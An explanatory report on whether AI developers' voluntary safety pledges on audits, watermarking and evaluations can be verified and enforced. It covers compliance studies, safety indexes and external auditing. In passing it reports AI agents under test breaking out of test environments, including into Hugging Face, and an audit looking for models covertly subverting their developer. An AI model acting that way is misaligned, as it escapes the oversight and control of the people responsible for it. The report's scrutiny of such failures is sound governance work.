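# Verifiable commitments to AI safety: can pledges on audits, watermarking and evaluations be enforced?

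## What makes a safety commitment verifiable and enforceable?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI that US President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) It belongs to a series of public promises that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have made since 2023. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check their work, mark AI-generated content and hold back models that they cannot make safe. Most of these promises are not law. How far they constrain a company depends on whether outsiders can tell if it is keeping its word, and on what happens if it is not.

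Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The text fills a single page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

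1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
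4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording on hacking follows incidents at three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all disclosed during 2026 that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

When the Accord was signed, its four layers had no deadline and no standard for auditors to judge whether a control was working. The companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards later. Business Standard noted that the Accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters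 that it was only "a start".

The White House filled one of these gaps on 3 December 2026, when it announced dates after meeting the signatories (its list has SpaceX instead of xAI). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January too. The article names no auditor and mentions no consequence for missing a date.

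### Commitments, verification and enforcement

A commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by a developer or a state that it will or will not do a particular thing. It is verifiable if someone other than its maker can establish whether the maker is keeping it. It is enforceable if someone can penalize the maker for breaking it or compel the maker to keep it.

A pledge can be verifiable without being enforceable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at stated danger levels. On the day of the French summit, anyone could check online whether a company had published one. But the signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and the Seoul text gave no regulator or court the power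 to order publication or fine a company that was late.

A 2023 pledge on model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, is the reverse case: it is enforceable in principle, but outsiders cannot verify it. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, as a possible enforcer. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of its governing statute, and has treated broken public promises as such practices before. Yet no outsider can see who inside a company has access to the weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and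 colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures, and eleven got zero for weight security. A zero means that the company had published nothing that earned credit, so outsiders cannot tell from the score whether its weights were guarded.

Verifiability and enforceability both come in degrees. The Seoul pledge is not wholly unenforceable, because the FTC might act against an American signatory that falsely claimed to have honoured it. And a government may be able to verify something that the public cannot. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme under which the federal government examines frontier models before their release. The framework behind the scheme was confidential, and in a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president to publish it. Officials who take part in such a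 scheme can see whether a company cooperates, while the public cannot even read what the company agreed to.

Pledges can be checked mainly through three practices. The first is the third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer's claims or practices meet a stated standard. The auditor may read documents, interview staff or inspect systems. Some developers have agreed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access.

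An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might give a model software with known flaws and count how many it exploits. In red-teaming, a form of evaluation that recurs in the pledges, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

A watermark is a detectable signal that a developer places in AI-generated content, such as a faint pattern in the pixels of an image. Provenance metadata serves the same purpose through a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made.

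### The main pledges since 2023

On 21 July 2023 the administration of President Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves the announcement, and the full text is in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies made eight commitments:

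1. to red-team their models, internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biological and cyber threats;
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights against theft and insider threats;
4. to encourage outsiders, through bounties, contests or prizes, to find and report flaws;
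5. to develop watermarking, provenance systems or both, so that users can tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, including the safety evaluations that they ran;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, from cancer to climate change.

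Where these commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. A company could therefore release a weaker model without red-teaming it and still meet its commitments. The watermarking commitment excludes text and the default voices of AI assistants, and it applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark. The companies intended all the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

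Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). On the day the first companies signed, Fortune (2023) observed that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The third layer of the 2026 Accord has much the same gap.

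The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories repeated most of the 2023 commitments. They also promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could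 not.

The promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, is much stronger than any made in 2023, but its wording leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government as appropriate, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or disproportionately reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should share those details with trusted actors. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking its adherence. A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

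Companies carry out the Seoul promise through safety frameworks, a few of which are older than the summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The frameworks are usually far more detailed than the joint declarations, naming categories of risk and the safeguards for each level. But each company writes, interprets and revises its framework on its own.

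The 2026 Accord covers fewer companies than the earlier pledges did, and the companies it covers are all American. It focuses more on how a company is organised, specifically who checks the controls and who hears about failures. None of its four layers contains a threshold or a promise to withhold a model. The parties left open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would carry them out regardless.

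### Pledges to do, to disclose and to stop

A promise to do something, such as protecting model weights or hiring an auditor, is verifiable only if the act leaves evidence that outsiders can examine. Outsiders can check that a company hired an auditor if it names the auditor, but they have almost no evidence of how it protects its weights until the weights are stolen. Watermarking is unusual because the 2023 signatories promised to supply tools that detect whether content came from their systems, and anyone with such a tool can test it on the company's own output.

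When a company promises to disclose something, such as a safety framework or a report on a new model, outsiders can see at once whether the document exists, but it is harder to establish whether it is true and complete. For example, if a report describes a week of testing for biological risk, a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the testers worked hard or the company left out the worst result. The Accord is weak on disclosure because its external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings.

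The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk requires a company to act only if a threshold is crossed. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would keep the promise. To check compliance after that, they need to know where the threshold lies, whether the model has crossed it, and what the company then did. The threshold may be public, but judging whether a model has crossed it depends on evaluations that the company usually runs or commissions, on a model that it may not have released. A company tempted to carry on can conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold, which is easier than openly breaking the promise.

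### Why a bare promise may not be believed

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the general difficulty of making a promise believable. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, and both would be better off if the kidnapper could rely on that promise. He cannot, because once free, the victim has no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful that the kidnapper could reveal. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because talking would hurt the victim too.

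In Schelling's sense, a person makes a commitment by giving up an option, or accepting a penalty for using it, in a way the other side can see. A declaration of intent alone is therefore not a commitment. Schelling noted that legal textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because lenders and customers would not depend on a promise from a firm that nobody could sue. He added that enforcing an agreement requires an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due, which correspond to the two properties defined above.

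A frontier developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model was easy to make in 2024, when no such model existed. Keeping it becomes hard when the company has spent heavily on training the model, expects large revenues from it and believes that a rival is a few months behind. Outsiders can foresee this as well as the company can, so they will trust the promise less, even if the executives who made it were sincere.

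Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender can send without giving anything up, that do not bind the sender and that the listener cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry information when the sender and the listener want similar things, but that it carries less as their interests diverge, until the listener does best to ignore it. Most developers gain from exchanging information about new ways of attacking AI models, so by this reasoning a bare promise to share it deserves some belief, and much more than a bare promise to forgo a profitable release.

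The escape clauses in the pledges make this worse, at least on Schelling's view. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", and need only explain the changes in public. A company could therefore relax a threshold that has become inconvenient. There is still a respectable case for the clause, since it also lets companies replace poor tests. Methods of testing AI were immature in 2024, and a company bound to that year's tests would soon be measuring the wrong things. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said in the same statement that regulation would have to accompany it.

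Public pledges can still have consequences for companies. The FTC may treat a broken pledge as deception. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that voluntary commitments such as the Accord can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. These consequences are real but uncertain, so how much they deter depends on how likely and how severe they are.

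### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a developer gains by breaking a pledge, p the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and F the penalty, in the same units as the gain. Breaking the pledge does not pay, on average, if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a promised round of outside testing and releasing a model early, and the chance of being caught and punished is one half. The penalty must then exceed $200 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If it were $150 million, the developer would expect to lose $75 million and gain $100 million, leaving it $25 million ahead on average.

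The chance p is the chance that an outsider discovers the breach multiplied by the chance that someone then punishes it. If each is one half, p falls to one quarter and the penalty in the example must exceed $400 million. Better verification raises the first chance, and a willing enforcer with clear legal powers raises the second. If either is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter a breach.

F can include any loss caused by the breach, such as a fine, lost customers, a lower share price or staff departures. The gain from a breach can also be very large. Basu cites a report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. If breaking a pledge raised the value of such a company by 1%, it would gain $14 billion. With a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $28 billion to deter the breach.

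The condition is a simplification. It assumes that a company decides by average outcomes, knows the odds and can pay any penalty it incurs. A company close to bankruptcy may not care whether a fine is large or enormous. The condition also applies only to breaches that a company chooses. The first layer of the Accord includes a result, that models do not enter systems in unintended ways. A penalty may make developers try harder to achieve this, but they could spend heavily on prevention and still fail if the necessary techniques have not been invented.

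### Four questions to put to any pledge

1. Is it specific? A promise to publish a framework by a given summit is specific enough for an outsider to say that a company has broken it. The 2023 promise to help address society's greatest challenges is not, and it is hard to imagine what a breach would look like. Wang and colleagues name underspecified commitments among the problems that future pledges should correct.

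2. Who can see whether its maker keeps it? The answer may be anyone, an auditor under a duty of confidence, a government, or only the company's own staff. It matters too whether those who can see are free to tell others.

3. Who can punish a breach? Candidates include customers, investors, courts, regulators and rival companies that made the same promise. Rivals are an awkward case, since companies that police one another may look like a cartel: according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

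4. Can its maker withdraw it? The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, and the Seoul signatories may change their approach if they explain why. A company may also be able to rewrite its own framework shortly before the release that the old version would have blocked. How much notice it must give, and whether anyone else has to agree, determines how far others can rely on the pledge in the meantime.

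## Have AI developers kept their commitments so far?

Most leading AI companies have published the documents they promised, but far fewer have shown how they guard their model weights or test for dangerous abilities. Four leading companies have also weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The most complete check on the 2023 commitments is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on every one. A company got 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. They counted only what companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

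The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. In the conference version of the study, Wang and colleagues report an average of 53% and scores of 80% for Anthropic, 77% for Google, 73% for Microsoft, and 67% for both Amazon and Meta.

The averages for the eight commitments lie much further apart:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
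|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Model weight security | 23% | 1 | 10 |

The study's summary gives a lower average for weight security, 17%, with eleven companies on zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which is among the zeros in the summary but receives full marks by default in the detailed scores because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. Weight security ranks last by either figure. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the highest scores through disclosure, with two points out of three each.

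Similar default points explain much of the 92% for watermarking. Companies whose models produce no sound or images, such as Anthropic, got all four points automatically. The eight companies whose models do produce them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

### How one indicator is scored

In the fourth commitment, companies promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their models. They could set up new bounties, contests or prizes, or include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting security flaws. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator.

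To score a company on its existing bug bounty program, two of the researchers independently looked for evidence that the program covered AI, and each had to cite a source and a passage. Where they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score. Adobe got the point because it had extended its program to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce has claimed credit for its bug bounty program under the commitment, but it got zero because it does not specify that the program covers its own AI systems.

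The two scorers agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. Two people who each awarded half of the points at random would agree about half the time, so the 76% is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

The bounty indicators are also flawed because a company could keep its promise by taking either option but had to take both to get full marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each got one point out of two, or 50%. If either option had been enough for full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

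### What the scores measure

The scores measure public evidence of action, so a company that complied without disclosing it gets zero. A company that discloses too little detail may also get no credit. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming because it did not show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, whether or not that model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold from the most powerful models on the market to the company's own best model.

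High scores can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

OpenAI got all three points for red-teaming. But a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of its model GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The study scored OpenAI on a later model, o1, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. Still, a company's own documents are unlikely to show that it rushed its tests.

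The same article quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often in a weak form. For example, the bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Wang and colleagues treat silence as failure, which may seem unfair because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They argue that the promises were public and prominent, that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and that companies control their own scores because they decide what to publish. They accept that complete openness about security could help thieves, but at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose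 more without much added risk.

This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, because the public has no reason to credit companies with work it cannot see, but the scores still do not measure how companies behave.

The researchers propose that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. The page gives Anthropic's own view of its compliance, but outsiders can at least use it to see which claims to check.

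### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by a fixed date, so it is easier to tell who kept that promise. By the French summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, at least nine of the sixteen original signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Several did so in the two weeks before the summit. xAI had only a draft, which it promised to replace within three months. It published the final version in August, about three months late.

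Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) missed the deadline by much more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, urges both to publish a full safety framework. The deadline had passed almost sixteen months before that date.

A published framework may also fall short of the promise to set risk thresholds and keep models below them. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to its release decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. It was unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

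### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April, after the public had been using the model for three weeks. The card was only a few pages long.

That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

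The two sides disagreed mainly about when the duty to report begins. Google had said it would publish a model card once the model left the experimental stage. Its critics thought the information was due as soon as the public could use the model, since calling a model experimental does not change its risks. The critics' position fits the purpose of the pledge better, because a safety report is most useful before people rely on a model. The wording is less clear. The Seoul text includes a commitment to transparency about how companies carry out their pledges, but it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. No body exists to interpret the text, so both sides could continue to claim they were right.

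### The AI Safety Index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, regularly grades developers. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies on topics they publish little about, such as whistleblower protections. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded each company in each area, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The final grades are averages of the experts' individual grades, which the institute keeps confidential.

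The Future of Life Institute gave these grades, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F:

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
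| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F |

Companies were weakest overall on existential safety, which concerns how they prepare for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Only Meta's overall grade rose from the winter, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades.

The index and the study of the White House commitments both place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at or near the top, but they use different standards. Wang and colleagues compared companies with the text of a promise, while the institute's panel judged them against its own view of what safety requires, so a company can get an F without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for example, was not an original signatory of either the 2023 or the 2024 pledges. The panel could consider things that a yes-or-no score leaves out, such as the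 quality of a test. But outsiders cannot reconstruct how seven experts with their own weightings arrived at a C, and several of the seven are prominent campaigners on AI risk.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

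### Withdrawing a pledge instead of breaking it

A company breaks a pledge if it fails to do what it promised while the pledge is in force, and withdraws a pledge if it cancels or narrows it before failing to comply. Withdrawal may leave people who relied on the pledge no better off than a breach would, but if the company withdraws openly, they at least know the pledge has changed. The company also faces less risk of enforcement, because an enforcer would have to show that it broke a promise that was no longer in force.

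Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented case. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" based on dangerous abilities and set the safeguards required at each level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

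Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 but still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was well short of the next threshold, and raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. These changes gave the company more room for judgement.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company publishes its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are "not hard commitments".

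Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
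- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers the case in which a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. That is when a developer would lose the most ground to competitors by pausing, and when the original promise would have mattered most.

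The new version also contains some promises that are easier to verify than those in the old one. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why the benefits justify the risks. About once a year, it will commission a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. When a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must receive a fuller copy and comment on it publicly. Anthropic's leadership decides whether a report meets the conditions for this outside review. Outsiders can therefore see more of the company's reasoning than before, but they have fewer grounds for saying that the company must stop.

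### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company paused while the others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

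The critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds under competition. Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and could have foreseen that they might be less careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company has basically given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still gives it credit for honesty, because he thinks officially breaking a commitment is better than silently breaking it later or quietly changing the policy just before a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore the promise.

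Whether a lone pause would make the world safer depends on how far behind the rivals are and how careful they are. If they are a few weeks behind and much less careful, Anthropic's argument is strong. If they are a year behind, Anthropic would lose little by pausing for several months and could prevent a disaster. A pause might also change what others do, for example by persuading a government that the danger is real. Anthropic gives this possibility little weight in its stated reasons, although it hopes to influence the industry by example in other ways.

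Even if Anthropic was right to change its mind, the episode weakens other pledges of this kind. Anthropic withdrew the promise through its own procedure, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another body within the company's governance. The company undertakes to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The changelog in a later edition of the policy lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, so anyone who relies on the policy has to keep checking which promises it still contains.

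### Duties that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google made their safeguards partly dependent on rivals' behavior before Anthropic did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

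The three clauses differ in how much an outsider can verify. OpenAI's applies after a rival's public release and requires an announcement, so outsiders can see that OpenAI has used the clause, though they may dispute whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. Anthropic's promises depend on how close its rivals are to a model that they may not have released, and on how well they control its risks. The public usually lacks this information, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little to be sure. Google's wording is the loosest because it does not specify how many developers, or which ones, must adopt similar safeguards.

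A company is more likely to keep a promise that does not require it to fall behind its rivals, so a conditional promise may be worth more than an absolute one that the company will drop under pressure. If every developer promised to pause when the others did, and could see what the others were doing, all of them could stop without any of them falling behind. But they could also keep these promises without ever pausing, because each company can wait for evidence that the rest are being careful, and one secretive rival is enough to prevent the others' conditions from being met.

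### What the better-kept pledges have in common

The pledges that companies have kept best tend to require little effort, and some help sell the product. All sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported evaluations for severe safety risks. All sixteen had also joined a forum on AI safety standards through their membership in a consortium run by a US government institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI received credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

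A common technical standard also seems to help. Six of the eight companies whose models produce sound or images sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets a standard for provenance metadata. All six got full marks for watermarking and provenance. The two companies outside the coalition, Stability AI and Apple, scored 75% and zero. These scores don't show that the standard caused the difference, because the sample is small and companies that already planned to label their output had more reason to join.

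Outsiders can also check a pledge that names a specific act and a fixed date. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework on time, and those that did not were easy to identify.

These patterns are suggestive at best. The White House scores count only public evidence, so pledges that leave a public trace were bound to score higher. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, also scored higher than the other signatories, averaging 74% against 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories, which include all six Forum members, scored well because their business already suited the commitments. If so, some of these companies may have promised little more than they would have done anyway.

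## What can outside auditors check inside an AI company?

The studies of the White House and Seoul pledges relied largely on what companies had published. An auditor who can use a company's systems, read its records and question its staff can check much more, including claims about unreleased models. But the company still decides how much the auditor sees, and it usually has some control over what the auditor can publish.

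*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as rigorous third-party auditing of safety and security, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an AI system can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's released products would have learned little about how the company supervised those agents.

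### From a claim to a published report

An audit needs a claim that evidence could contradict. "Our models are safe" is too vague. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a more precise task in an audit that OpenAI announced in November 2026. It will look for "subversion", which means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In slightly plainer words, they are:

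1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

These claims require different evidence. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs records of what the models did inside OpenAI. A single recorded attempt would refute the claim, but Apollo could confirm it only if the records were complete and Apollo could recognise an attempt in them.

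The auditor and the company then agree on access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and what is published. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. Otherwise an auditor may only confirm that the company passed tests it chose itself.

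An auditor may conclude that a company has not adequately supported a claim, without finding the claim false. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, reached this conclusion about the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

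Before publication, the company usually sees the auditor's draft and may ask for redactions of material it does not want the public to see. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to correct factual errors at this stage, but should not unduly influence the conclusions. The auditor can then publish a summary or a redacted version, and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator.

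Even an accurate report can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

### What each kind of access reveals

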